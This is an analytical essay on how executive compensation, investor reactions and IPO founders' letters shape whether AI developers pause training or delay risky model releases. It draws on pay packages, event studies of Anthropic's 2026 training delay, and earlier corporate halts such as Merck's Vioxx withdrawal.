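Options also reward risk. Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. If she delays it, the share price stays at $100. If she releases it, there is an even chance that the price rises to $130 or that an accident sends it to $50, for an average of $90. Shareholders would lose an average of $10 a share from the release, so an executive with 10,000 shares would lose $100,000 on average. But if she instead holds 50,000 options with an exercise price of $100 that are about to expire, a delay leaves them worthless, while a release gives her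 an even chance of making $1.5 million with no risk of a loss.

Microsoft gives its top executives no stock options because, according to its proxy statement, options can create "an asymmetrical incentive to take unnecessary or excessive risks". Meta, by contrast, granted options to its top executives in 2026.

### The latest packages

| Executive | Package | Share in stock | Targets | AI growth, market value or technical milestone |
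|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | $96.5 million in the year to June 2025 | 87% | Revenue growth and return against the S&P 500 | AI growth, as part of cloud revenue |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | Up to $692 million over three years | 99%, about half of it in Waymo and Wing | Return against the S&P 100, and the value of Waymo and Wing | None for AI models |
| Senior executives, Meta | Restricted shares and 653,865 options each | All of the new award | Share prices from $1,116 to $3,727 | Market value |
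| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Up to 1.3 billion shares | All of both awards | Market value, a Mars colony and data centers in space | Market value and technical milestones |

Nadella's pay comes closest to having a target for AI growth. Growth in revenue from Azure and other cloud services, which include AI services billed by use, counts for 35% of the annual score on his performance shares. In the 2025 financial year this revenue grew 34.6% against a target of 36.8%, so that part of the award paid 85.5% of its target amount.

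Each percentage point below the Azure target therefore cost him about 6.6% of that part. If a release delay cut growth by another three points, he would lose roughly 8,400 shares, worth about $4.2 million in September 2026. This estimate uses the 2025 weights and award size and ignores the adjustment for Microsoft's ranking.

A lower share price would cost Nadella much more. According to Williams (2026) in *Insider Selling*, Nadella sold 86,525 shares on 1 September at an average of $501.46 and still directly owned 486,763. A 20% fall would take about $49 million off the value of those shares. It could also shrink his unvested awards. Microsoft's ranking increased the payout on his 2023 performance shares by 50%, the maximum. If a 20% fall had eliminated that increase, the award would have been worth 47% less.

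Renting out idle chips during a training halt might at first help Nadella meet the Azure target. His pay therefore discourages a release delay more clearly than it discourages a short training halt.

Nadella's pay for the 2026 financial year was $90.6 million, about 6% less than the year before (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Gaming caused the drop, and Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* describes it as the only division below target. Shareholders are due to cast their advisory vote on the package on 8 December.

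Alphabet gave Pichai a new award in March 2026. His salary remains $2 million and he gets no bonus, Fortune (2026) reported. He will also receive $84 million in restricted stock that vests monthly over three years. Performance shares with a target value of $126 million can pay up to $252 million, or nothing if Alphabet underperforms the S&P 100, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet handed Sundar Pichai a $692M pay package*.

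The rest of Pichai's award depends on the value of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and Wing, which delivers packages by drone. Alphabet set target payouts of about $130 million for the Waymo part and about $45 million for the Wing part, and each can pay twice that. No performance target mentions Gemini or Google DeepMind. A delay to a Gemini model would therefore affect the award mainly through Alphabet's share price, and should have little effect on the Waymo and Wing parts.

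Meta granted its first executive stock options since its 2012 IPO as it competed in the AI race, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026). The options went to the technology, product, operating and finance chiefs, but not to Zuckerberg. *Meta's New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) also lists restricted shares for the same four executives, with 43,267 for the finance chief and 79,324 for each of the others.

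Meta's shares were at $671.34 in April, and Fortune (2026) calculated that they would have to rise 66% before even the options with the lowest exercise price paid anything. Those with the highest exercise price require a market value of $9.46 trillion. If Meta's market value reaches about $9 trillion, four executives could make up to $921 million each, according to The Next Web's *Meta grants executives up to $921 million in stock options* (2026).

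A 20% fall from the April price would reduce the value of each of the larger grants of restricted shares by about $10.7 million. The share price would then have to rise 108% to reach the exercise price of even the lowest-priced options. An executive in that position might prefer a risky release to a safe delay that left the options worthless.

Reports differ on the executives' deadline. Fortune (2026) gave 2031 as the date for the $9 trillion goal. Finance News Network's *Meta Offers Executives Massive Stock Option Packages* reports that the price targets must be met by 14 February 2028, though some options can vest until August 2030. A six-month training halt would be a much bigger obstacle under the earlier deadline.

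Musk has the most extreme targets. He will receive all of one award of 1 billion shares only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a Mars colony of at least 1 million people, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). A second award of about 300 million shares, which replaced one from xAI, depends on SpaceX's market value and on 100 terawatts of data centers in space, nearly thirty times the world's average electricity use. Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) valued the two awards at about $760 billion in total if SpaceX meets its highest market value targets.

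The space data center milestone is the only technical one in these packages that concerns AI. It rewards Musk for building computing capacity, whatever SpaceX uses it for, so he could in principle meet it without training new models. But an indefinite, industry-wide halt to training would remove much of the reason to build data centers on that scale.

### Whether pay changes decisions

Some of the best evidence on how share-based pay affects executives' decisions comes from the dates when their stock vests. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), by Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, compared quarters in which a chief executive had more or less stock and options due to vest. Executives who can soon sell have a stronger reason to care about the current share price. Boards had set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates probably didn't depend on the company's current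 opportunities. When more stock and options were vesting, research and capital spending grew more slowly, and companies tended to issue more positive earnings guidance.

Vesting also affects when companies release news. Edmans and three colleagues found in 2018 that companies released 20% more discretionary news in months when the chief executive's stock vested than in the months before. The share price rose temporarily, and the chief executives sold shares soon afterward.

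Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner studied hundreds of companies that let executives' options vest early, around 2005, to avoid an accounting charge. The executives could sell sooner for a reason unrelated to the business, and the companies then cut investment. This result makes it harder to dismiss the findings of Edmans and colleagues as a coincidence of timing.

The evidence on options is more mixed. Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend studied pay plans that fixed the size of option grants for several years and then reset it, which made the grants jump suddenly. In 2017 they reported that a 10% increase in new options made a company's share price 2.8–4.2% more volatile, mainly because the company borrowed more. But Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu found little change in risk-taking when companies sharply cut their use of options after the same accounting change. Borrowing more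 is also a different kind of risk from releasing an unsafe model.

None of these studies looked at safety decisions. Slowing research spending in a vesting quarter saves money, as a training halt would, but the executives were probably trying to support the share price. A halt would lower the price if investors learned of it and sold.

Pay could more plausibly affect when an executive makes a decision. Suppose a vice president's shares vest on 31 August, and on 10 August she hears about a worrying but inconclusive test. If she orders a retest and the model fails again, she may have to stop trading because she knows a halt is likely. She can avoid this by ordering the retest in September, after she has sold. She could do this without opposing a pause, and the company might keep training or selling a dangerous model for three more weeks.

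A board can reduce this temptation by spreading out the vesting dates. Pichai's restricted stock vests every month, so no single month's share price matters much. Microsoft's senior executives other than Nadella have restricted stock that vests every six months, in larger amounts.

### Founders, hired executives and staff

Pay is unlikely to decide whether Musk would halt xAI's training. Roytburg (2026) put his SpaceX stake at roughly $700 billion at the expected IPO valuation. A 20% fall would cost him $140 billion on paper, but he would still have $560 billion, and the other shareholders could not outvote him. Zuckerberg kept spending on AI despite the fall in Meta's shares in 2025, so a new bonus would be unlikely to change his mind either.

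Nadella is very rich too, and might accept a $49 million loss to prevent an accident. But unlike Musk, he can lose his job over a low share price, and Microsoft bars him from hedging his shares against a fall. Most chief executives in the vesting studies were hired managers too, so the results apply better to Nadella and Pichai than to the founders.

A vice president is probably even more sensitive to the share price than the chief executive. Suppose she earns a salary of $400,000 and has $3 million of unvested stock. A 20% fall in the share price would cost her $600,000, or a year and a half of salary. She can't order a halt to a program, but she may decide which test results to send to the people who can. A board that relies on her reports needs to consider her incentives as well as the chief executive's.

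Most of the people who would lose stock in a pause are ordinary employees. Alphabet recorded about $22.8 billion of stock-based pay in 2024, and Meta about $16.7 billion. Alphabet more recently recorded a $2.1 billion charge for employee pay linked to Waymo's valuation, according to the news site Briefly. An engineer who supports a halt on safety grounds may still resent losing part of a house deposit.

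Employees can also act together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many also supported Altman or distrusted the board, so it is unclear how much the money mattered. A board considering a long halt would still need to consider the risk of a similar revolt.

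### Pay that rewards caution

Microsoft already pays executives partly for security. After hackers linked to China broke into its email systems in 2023, Nadella asked for a smaller bonus. He received $5.2 million in cash for the 2024 financial year, about half of what he would have received under the formula. The following year, Microsoft made security 10% of his target cash bonus. It scored him at 140% on this part and paid him $1.05 million for it.

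"Security" here means cybersecurity. This measure could give Nadella a small reason to protect a model's weights from theft, but he could release a dangerous model and still get full marks for security if the company's systems were well protected.

The next table applies four designs to Nadella's 2025 pay. The second and third are hypothetical.

| Design | Money at stake | When he loses it |
|---|---|---|
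| Security as 10% of the cash bonus | $0.75 million at target, $1.5 million at most | Microsoft's security is poor |
| Safety as 60% of the cash bonus | $4.5 million at target, $9 million at most | Microsoft misses its safety goals |
| Five extra years before he can sell one year's stock | $84.2 million | The share price falls during those years |
| Recovery of one year's incentive pay | $93.8 million | The company restates its accounts or he is involved in serious misconduct |

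The 60% figure comes from Boeing, which based that share of the annual bonus in its commercial aircraft unit on safety and quality after a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX planes in January 2024. Even a bonus like this would put much less of Nadella's money at risk than he would lose if the share price fell 20%.

Safety bonuses can also be based on the wrong measure. In April 2010, an explosion on Transocean's Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety and paid executives bonuses for it, because its formula relied on accident rates across the whole business. After public criticism, its top executives donated that money to a victims' fund. Similarly, if an AI developer rewarded managers for the number of safety tests passed, they might make the tests easier. The developer could instead use outside evaluators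 and pay managers for reporting failures promptly.

A simpler change would be to adjust the revenue targets. If a board delays a model for safety reasons, it can remove the model's expected revenue from the targets, so that executives don't lose their bonuses for complying. In the Azure example this would cost Microsoft about $4.2 million, a tiny amount for the company. The adjustment would not offset the fall in the value of Nadella's own shares.

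Longer holding periods affect much more money. An executive who can't sell until 2032 has little reason to care about a three-month dip in 2027, but would lose a lot of money if a model released that year caused a disaster before 2032. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared companies where shareholder proposals for long-term pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed, and found that passing one led companies to invest more in innovation and in relationships with employees, customers and others. Longer holding periods would help least if a company halted a program permanently, because the executive would still own the shares when they lost their value.

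Microsoft's current rules let Nadella sell most of the shares he directly owns. He must own shares worth 15 times his salary, or $37.5 million, and he directly owns more than six times that amount.

Boards can also make executives' pay less dependent on the share price. Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn (2013) studied companies whose risk of lawsuits rose when scientists linked chemicals they used to cancer. The companies' boards responded by reducing managers' exposure to the share price. Managers with less to gain from options then borrowed less, kept more cash and cut research spending. An AI developer's board could do the same if its models showed signs of becoming more dangerous, although executives might demand more salary in return.

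A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already awarded. Microsoft's policy covers cash and stock if an executive committed, knew about or deliberately ignored a significant legal or compliance violation. Nadella could lose nearly all of a year's pay under it, far more than the security bonus. But releasing a model that fails the company's tests may not break any law, and the policy doesn't explicitly cover breaches of Microsoft's safety framework. The board could add them, and an executive who ignored Microsoft's promise in the framework to pause would then risk tens of millions of dollars, about as much as the executive might lose if a pause drove the share price down.

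## How share prices responded to delays and halts

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced that it had postponed training its next model for safety reasons. This is the most direct evidence so far of how investors respond to a pause at a company whose business depends on AI models, and it shows that they don't always punish one. But the shares were so volatile, and there was so much other news that day, that the delay may have had little to do with the gain. Older halts in other industries suggest that investors care most about what they learn about the product from a halt.

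### What Anthropic announced

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

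Nolan reports that dozens of Anthropic's technical employees had already switched to alignment, security and monitoring, and that the company was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

Investors also learned from the same essay that Anthropic did not plan a program halt, because Amodei wrote that stopping AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. A buyer could have liked either the rejection of a halt or the proposed laws and still disliked the delay.

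Some readers doubted that the delay would hurt Anthropic much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and would use its chips for the later stages of training during the halt. If so, the halt would be much like the normal gap between training runs.

### Taking out the market's move

Economists measure reactions like this with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved anyway, given what the market did that day, and subtract it from the actual move. The remainder is the abnormal return:

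abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a β of 2 typically rises 2% when the market rises 1%. α is the share's average daily return when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. Researchers normally estimate both from returns on 100 or more trading days before the event.

Anthropic had traded for only six days before its announcement, far too few to estimate α and β usefully, so any calculation has to assume their values. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). An α of zero and a β of 2 give Anthropic an expected return of 2.9% and an abnormal return of about 13%. The table shows the abnormal return under other assumptions.

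| Comparison | Expected move | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, β of 1 | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| Nasdaq, β of 2 | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| Nasdaq, β of 3 | 4.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of Alphabet, CoreWeave and Nebius | About 8% | About 8% |

The result depends less on β than on which stocks Anthropic is compared with. Alphabet gained 7.35% that day, and Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reported that CoreWeave was up almost 9% and Nebius almost 8% shortly before the close. Comparing Anthropic with these three removes about half of its gain, while comparing it with Nvidia, which rose only 1.37%, removes hardly any.

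The next step is to check whether the abnormal return is unusually large for that share. Anthropic's shares fell 9% early on 24 November, according to *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026). On 27 November, the last trading day before the essay, they gained 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (EconoTimes, 2026). With a β of 2, that is an abnormal return of more than 6% on a day without any news of a pause. If the standard deviation of Anthropic's daily abnormal returns is 7%, an abnormal return of 13% is 1.9 standard deviations, just short of the level at which researchers usually rule out chance. For a steadier share such as Microsoft's, the same return would be overwhelming evidence that the move was not due to chance.

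### What else moved the shares that day

Even a statistically significant abnormal return would not prove that the delay caused it. An event study treats everything that affected the company that day, but not the market as a whole, as part of the event's effect. 정 (2026) writes in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* that Reuters had reported that Anthropic found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cybersecurity shares jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. Investors may have bought Anthropic for the same reason, since a company that can find such weaknesses has something valuable to sell. 정 also mentions bargain hunters, because Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

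The timing of the gain also suggests other causes. Lotz (2026) published *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before trading began. The shares opened about 7% higher. Shortly before the close, Reuters still reported a gain of only 11%, which then grew to 15.86%. Investors usually react to simple news within minutes, so the opening jump is a better guide to the announcement's effect than the whole day's gain. They may need longer to react to an essay of more than 4,000 words, but probably not until late afternoon.

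Investors may also have expected a delay of some kind. Anthropic had told them about an earlier one before its IPO, and a share price reacts only to the unexpected part of the news. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, wrote that expectations for Anthropic already allowed for short delays, given its history. He did not expect "material impacts" on revenue unless the company extended the delay, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Rob Oliver of Baird began covering the shares that week with a buy recommendation and predicted a strong year for AI adoption.

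The evidence suggests that investors did not treat a six-week training halt as a disaster, even at a company with no other large business. They may have welcomed it, but one day of trading is not enough to establish that.

### The fall a week later

The shares kept rising and closed at $126 on 4 December. On the evening of Sunday 6 December, Amodei posted that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should stop alone, but that he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China (*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, Betz, 2026). He thought China was unlikely to agree. He thought a worldwide slowdown, enforced partly through limits on chip exports, was more realistic and could give safety researchers another year or two.

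Anthropic's shares were down about 3% before the market opened on Monday, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *หุ้น Anthropic ร่วง 3%* (2026). They later traded 7.4% lower at $116.63, according to البيان's *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

Even an industry-wide pause would cost Anthropic the revenue it expects from future models, which accounts for most of what its shareholders paid for. Without that loss, one might have expected the opposite reactions to the two announcements, because rivals can get ahead only when a single company halts.

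But Amodei's remarks can hardly explain the whole fall. Suppose a global pause would halve Anthropic's value. To cause a 7.4% drop, his post would have had to raise investors' estimate of the probability of a pause by about 15 percentage points, yet he had just told them a pause was unlikely. If the post raised their estimate by 2 points, it would explain a fall of 1%.

Al Bayan gives several other reasons. The shares had risen for seven trading days in a row, and investors were again questioning the high valuations of AI companies. About 303 million Anthropic shares were also due to become available for sale for the first time on 15 December. They were worth about $34 billion at the 2 December price, and some investors may have sold early to avoid the rush.

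### Private labs and their listed part-owners

Two earlier interruptions happened at developers that had no publicly traded shares at the time. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The listed companies most closely tied to the two developers were their part-owners, including Amazon and Alphabet for Anthropic and Microsoft for OpenAI.

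The share prices of public companies that own stakes in AI developers are a poor measure of delays and halts. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, though later funding rounds may have reduced that. Suppose it still owned a quarter, OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion, and shelving a model cut that value by 10%. Microsoft would lose about $31 billion, or 0.8% of its market value of about $3.7 trillion in early September, which is well within the range of an ordinary day's price movement.

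The part-owners have other interests in the labs. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so a withdrawal could reduce both its revenue and the value of its stake. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic but competes with it, and customers who lose access to Claude may switch to Gemini. If Alphabet's shares didn't move, investors might have thought that the withdrawal was harmless or that the two effects canceled out.

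Anthropic's later sales are more informative. البيان puts the company's revenue at about $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $17 billion of that, more than in the whole first half of the year, came in the third quarter, which began on the day Anthropic restored the models. Sales might have grown even faster without the withdrawal, but 19 days without its best models did not drive Anthropic's customers away for good.

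Since September, OpenAI has cut the valuation it was seeking in a new funding round from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, or 11%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by MarketWatch. The reported reasons were doubts about its valuation and its ability to raise cash, along with Anthropic's lower-than-expected valuation at its IPO. Shelving a model could have added to those doubts, but private valuations change too rarely for anyone to separate the causes.

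### Halts in other industries

Listed companies have stopped selling or developing products for safety or ethical reasons many times before. The table compares Anthropic's delay with four of these decisions.

| Halt | Revenue at stake | Did rivals stop too? | New defect revealed? | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck withdraws Vioxx, 2004 | About 11% of sales | No | Yes | Down 27% |
| CVS ends tobacco sales, 2014 | About 1.6% of sales | No | No | Down about 1% |
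| Amazon stops police use of its facial recognition, 2020 | Very little | IBM and Microsoft did | No | Down 3.4%, with the S&P 500 down 5.9% |
| GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis, 2024 | Almost none | No | No | Up about 3% after hours |
| Anthropic delays training, 2026 | None at first | Some had delayed releases | No | Up 15.9%, with the Nasdaq up 1.5% |

Merck, a drug company, withdrew its painkiller Vioxx on 30 September 2004. A trial had found that patients who took it for more than 18 months had about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes of those who took a placebo. The shares fell 27% in a day, a loss of about $27 billion in market value. The S&P 500 barely moved, so almost the entire fall was an abnormal return.

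CVS, a pharmacy chain, announced in February 2014 that it would stop selling cigarettes because they did not fit its plans to become a health care company. It expected to lose about $2 billion in annual sales. The shares fell about 1% that day but rose by roughly a third over the year.

In June 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd by a police officer, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later, Amazon barred the police from using its own system for a year. The next day, Microsoft announced a similar limit and Amazon's shares fell 3.4%. The market fell 5.9% that day on fears of a second wave of Covid-19, so Amazon's abnormal return was +2.5%, assuming a β of 1. This doesn't show that investors welcomed the moratorium, because Amazon was likely to gain from more lockdowns and its income from selling facial recognition to the police was negligible.

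GM ended its Cruise robotaxi program in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. California had suspended Cruise's permit in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. GM cited growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Investors were pleased to be rid of the losses, so the halt is weak evidence of how they would react to stopping something profitable.

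### What investors punished

Lost revenue explains part of the pattern. The four companies whose shares held up gave up little or no current revenue, while Merck gave up a drug with $2.5 billion in yearly sales. But even if half of those sales were profit, and Merck could have kept earning it for ten years, the total would have been $12.5 billion, less than half of what shareholders lost on the day.

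Much of the rest probably came from what the withdrawal revealed. Millions of people had taken Vioxx, and investors could foresee lawsuits, which Merck agreed to settle for $4.85 billion in 2007. They also had reason to doubt a similar drug that Merck was developing. A month after the withdrawal, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents suggesting that Merck had worried about the heart risks for years, and the shares fell nearly 10% more. By contrast, CVS's decision to stop selling cigarettes revealed nothing new about their dangers.

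Amodei distinguished Anthropic's delay from bad news of this kind. He denied that an incident had prompted it and presented it as a choice "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did reveal a defect, but customers had not yet used the model, so they could not sue over harm from it. An AI developer's position would be closer to Merck's if it withdrew a model because it had been quietly damaging the businesses that relied on it.

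The effect of rivals' behavior is harder to judge. Pfizer kept selling Celebrex, a competing painkiller, and its shares rose slightly on the day Merck withdrew Vioxx. CVS's rivals also kept selling cigarettes, but CVS had too little at stake for this to matter much. Anthropic was not the only company slowing down. Google had restricted its best model, and one of StanislavKrym's commenters thought safety problems had set OpenAI back about as much as the delay had set back Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that OpenAI wants to pace its development. Investors who believed this had less reason to fear that Anthropic would lose its position because of a six-week delay.

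Merck's loss reflected the bad news about its product as well as the decision to stop selling it. Suppose a developer's shares trade at $100 and the company discovers a dangerous fault in its main product. If it halts sales and announces the fault, the price drops to $75. If it carries on and customers discover the fault a year later, the price drops to $55. An event study of the halt would show a 25% loss because it measures the effects of the halt and the bad news together. But the board can choose only whether to halt, and halting leaves shareholders $20 a share better off than carrying on.

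The examples also probably understate the usual cost of a halt, because companies are more willing to stop things they can afford to lose. Merck, which gave up about a ninth of its sales, is the exception. A program halt at Anthropic that included existing models would eliminate nearly all of its revenue, so a 15.9% rise on news of a six-week training halt doesn't show how its shareholders would respond to a program halt.

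## Founders' letters that put mission before profit

Shareholders may accept a pause more readily if the company warned them before they bought shares that it would sometimes put other things ahead of profit. Google did this in 2004 with a founders' letter, a personal statement to investors that accompanies the documents for an IPO. Facebook, Etsy and Anthropic later published their own. A founders' letter makes it harder for investors to complain that the company misled them about its priorities, but it rarely contains an enforceable promise.

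### What a letter does in law

Google and Facebook put their letters in the S-1, the registration document for an IPO, so the letters were subject to the strict rules on false statements in IPO documents. But founders mostly write about their hopes and intentions. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hoped to make Google "an institution that makes the world a better place", and no court could decide whether they have succeeded.

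Courts take a similar view of more detailed promises. Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, promoted the company's ethics code and then resigned in 2010 over his own conduct. Shareholders sued over the fall in the share price, but in 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled that an ethics code expresses a company's aspirations and does not guarantee compliance. Founders can drop a promise made in a letter without asking anyone, but if they put a mission in the company's charter, directors have to follow it and changing it takes a shareholder vote.

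The letters work better as warnings. Page and Brin told new investors in Google that they "will have little ability to influence its strategic decisions". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines Facebook's 'social mission'* suggested that investors could also read Facebook's letter as a warning. Someone who bought shares after reading either letter would struggle to claim that the founders had promised to maximize profit every year.

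A warning about priorities doesn't excuse a company that hides bad news. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value within four months of its 2012 IPO. Investors sued, alleging that Facebook had warned that the move to mobile phones might hurt revenue when it knew this was already happening. Facebook settled for $35 million. Similarly, an AI developer could not use a letter about safety to justify concealing a failed test.

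The founders of Google and Facebook did not renounce profit. Page and Brin wrote, "We recognize that our duty is to advance our shareholders' interests," and argued that doing good would serve those interests in the long run. Zuckerberg (2012), in *Facebook IPO*, likewise predicted that focusing on the mission would create the most value for shareholders over time. Delaware law allows this position, but the craigslist directors got into trouble for going further. A board that halted training could cite such a letter as evidence that it had always managed for the long term, but it would still need a business reason for the halt.

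### Google

Page and Brin called their letter an "Owner's Manual", a title they took from Warren Buffett. They promised to plan three to five years ahead and to accept worse short-term results if that helped the company in the long run. They refused to give earnings guidance, because managers who chase short-term targets are "as pointless as a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour". Under the heading "Don't be evil", they wrote that Google would do better in the long term by doing good things for the world, "even if we forgo some short term gains".

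They backed these promises with shares that carried ten votes each. Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, expected to hold 37.6% of the votes after the IPO, and a larger share as other early owners sold. The founders returned to the subject in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, when they proposed the non-voting Class C shares.

The table compares four of the promises with what Google did later. The record of letters comes from Alphabet's *Founders' Letters* page.

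| Promise in 2004 | What Google did later |
|---|---|
| Give no earnings guidance | Still gives none for revenue or profit, but forecasts capital spending |
| Send shareholders a founders' letter every year | Stopped after the 2018 letter |
| Take no payment for including anything in search results | Began charging every shop in its product search in 2012, under a "sponsored" label, and brought back free listings in 2020 |
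| "Don't be evil" | Moved the phrase from the start of its code of conduct to the last line in 2018 |

Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* called the phrase "Don't be evil" the company's "moral compass" for hard choices. Google faced one such choice in China, where it had agreed to censor its search results. In January 2010, after hackers in China broke into its systems, Google announced that it would stop censoring, and it gave up most of its search business there. Co-founder Sergey Brin had pushed for the decision. But by 2018 Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for China. It abandoned the project after employees protested.

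Employees also prompted Google's most specific ethical promise. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June it published a set of AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

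Google removed the weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. By then Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all opened their models to some defense work, so Google had been giving up business that its rivals were taking. Alphabet reported results the same day and announced plans to spend about $75 billion on capital equipment that year. Its shares fell about 7% the next day, but analysts blamed the spending and slower cloud growth.

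Outside shareholders could not have forced Google to drop the pledge, because Page and Brin had the votes to keep it. The two founders either agreed with the change or did not care enough to stop it.

### Facebook

"We don't build services to make money," Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his 2012 letter, "we make money to build better services." He said Facebook's social mission was to make the world more open and connected. He also told new investors that he would work hard to make their shares valuable, as he had already promised employees. Fortune (2012) found the line about money disingenuous, since Facebook's greatest success was using people's data to help advertisers.

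Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes because his shares carried ten votes each and agreements let him vote some other investors' shares. The mission had no protection, and he rewrote it in 2017 to focus on building communities and bringing the world closer together.

Later that year, after criticism of Russian propaganda on Facebook, Zuckerberg told investors that new spending on security would significantly reduce profits. "Protecting our community is more important than maximizing our profits," he said. When the company forecast slower growth and lower margins in July 2018, its shares fell 19% in a day, but he kept spending on security. This is good evidence that a founder with control can put safety ahead of the share price. The leaked documents on misinformation in the *McRitchie* case are evidence against this.

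Zuckerberg came under more pressure when Meta's shares fell in 2022. In October, days after Altimeter asked for large cuts, he asked investors to be patient. Two weeks later he announced the first job cuts, and 10,000 more followed in March 2023. Meta ended 2023 with 22% fewer employees than a year earlier. But he did not give up the metaverse, the project that investors disliked most.

Meta has since begun paying dividends, starting in 2024, while also spending much more on Zuckerberg's plans. Its capital spending forecast for 2026 is about five times what it spent in 2023, and the money is going mainly into AI. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a new statement of purpose promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He still has the freedom he described in 2012 to spend Meta's profits on the services he wants to build, though he now wants to build different ones.

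His 2012 letter would also be a poor basis for a pause. He complained that growing companies become more afraid of making mistakes than of losing opportunities, and wrote, "The riskiest thing is to take no risks." A company that put that mission before profit would be more likely to release a model early than to hold it back.

### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, went public in April 2015. Quartz's *The Google founders’ 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today* describes how the letter from Etsy's chief executive, Chad Dickerson, followed Google's in form and content. Dickerson argued that a company could make a profit while treating its sellers, employees and the environment well. He also said Etsy would not give quarterly or annual earnings guidance, though by 2016 it was giving investors a three-year forecast.

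Etsy had no special voting shares. Its main device was its status as a certified B Corp, a label that a nonprofit called B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. B Lab can take the label away, but it has no vote and cannot stop a board from changing course. (Certification is also different from being a public benefit corporation, which is a legal form.)

Costs were growing quickly, and by the spring of 2017 Etsy's shares traded at about $11, compared with $16 at the IPO. In May the hedge fund Black-and-White Capital, which owned about 2% of the company, publicly called for lower costs and a possible sale. On the same day Etsy reported a quarterly loss, cut 80 jobs and replaced Dickerson with Josh Silverman, one of its directors. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, soon revealed stakes. By the end of June, Etsy had announced cuts to more than a fifth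 of its workforce.

Silverman also broke up the team responsible for Etsy's social and environmental work. B Lab required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to keep its certification. Etsy decided not to, and its certification lapsed at the end of 2017. Its shares had almost doubled since May.

The activists may only have sped up a change that the board already wanted, because Etsy was losing money and its growth had slowed. Etsy also didn't give up every social goal, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its shipping. But unlike Zuckerberg in 2022, Dickerson could not ask investors to wait, because they had the votes to replace the board that employed him.

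### SpaceX and Anthropic

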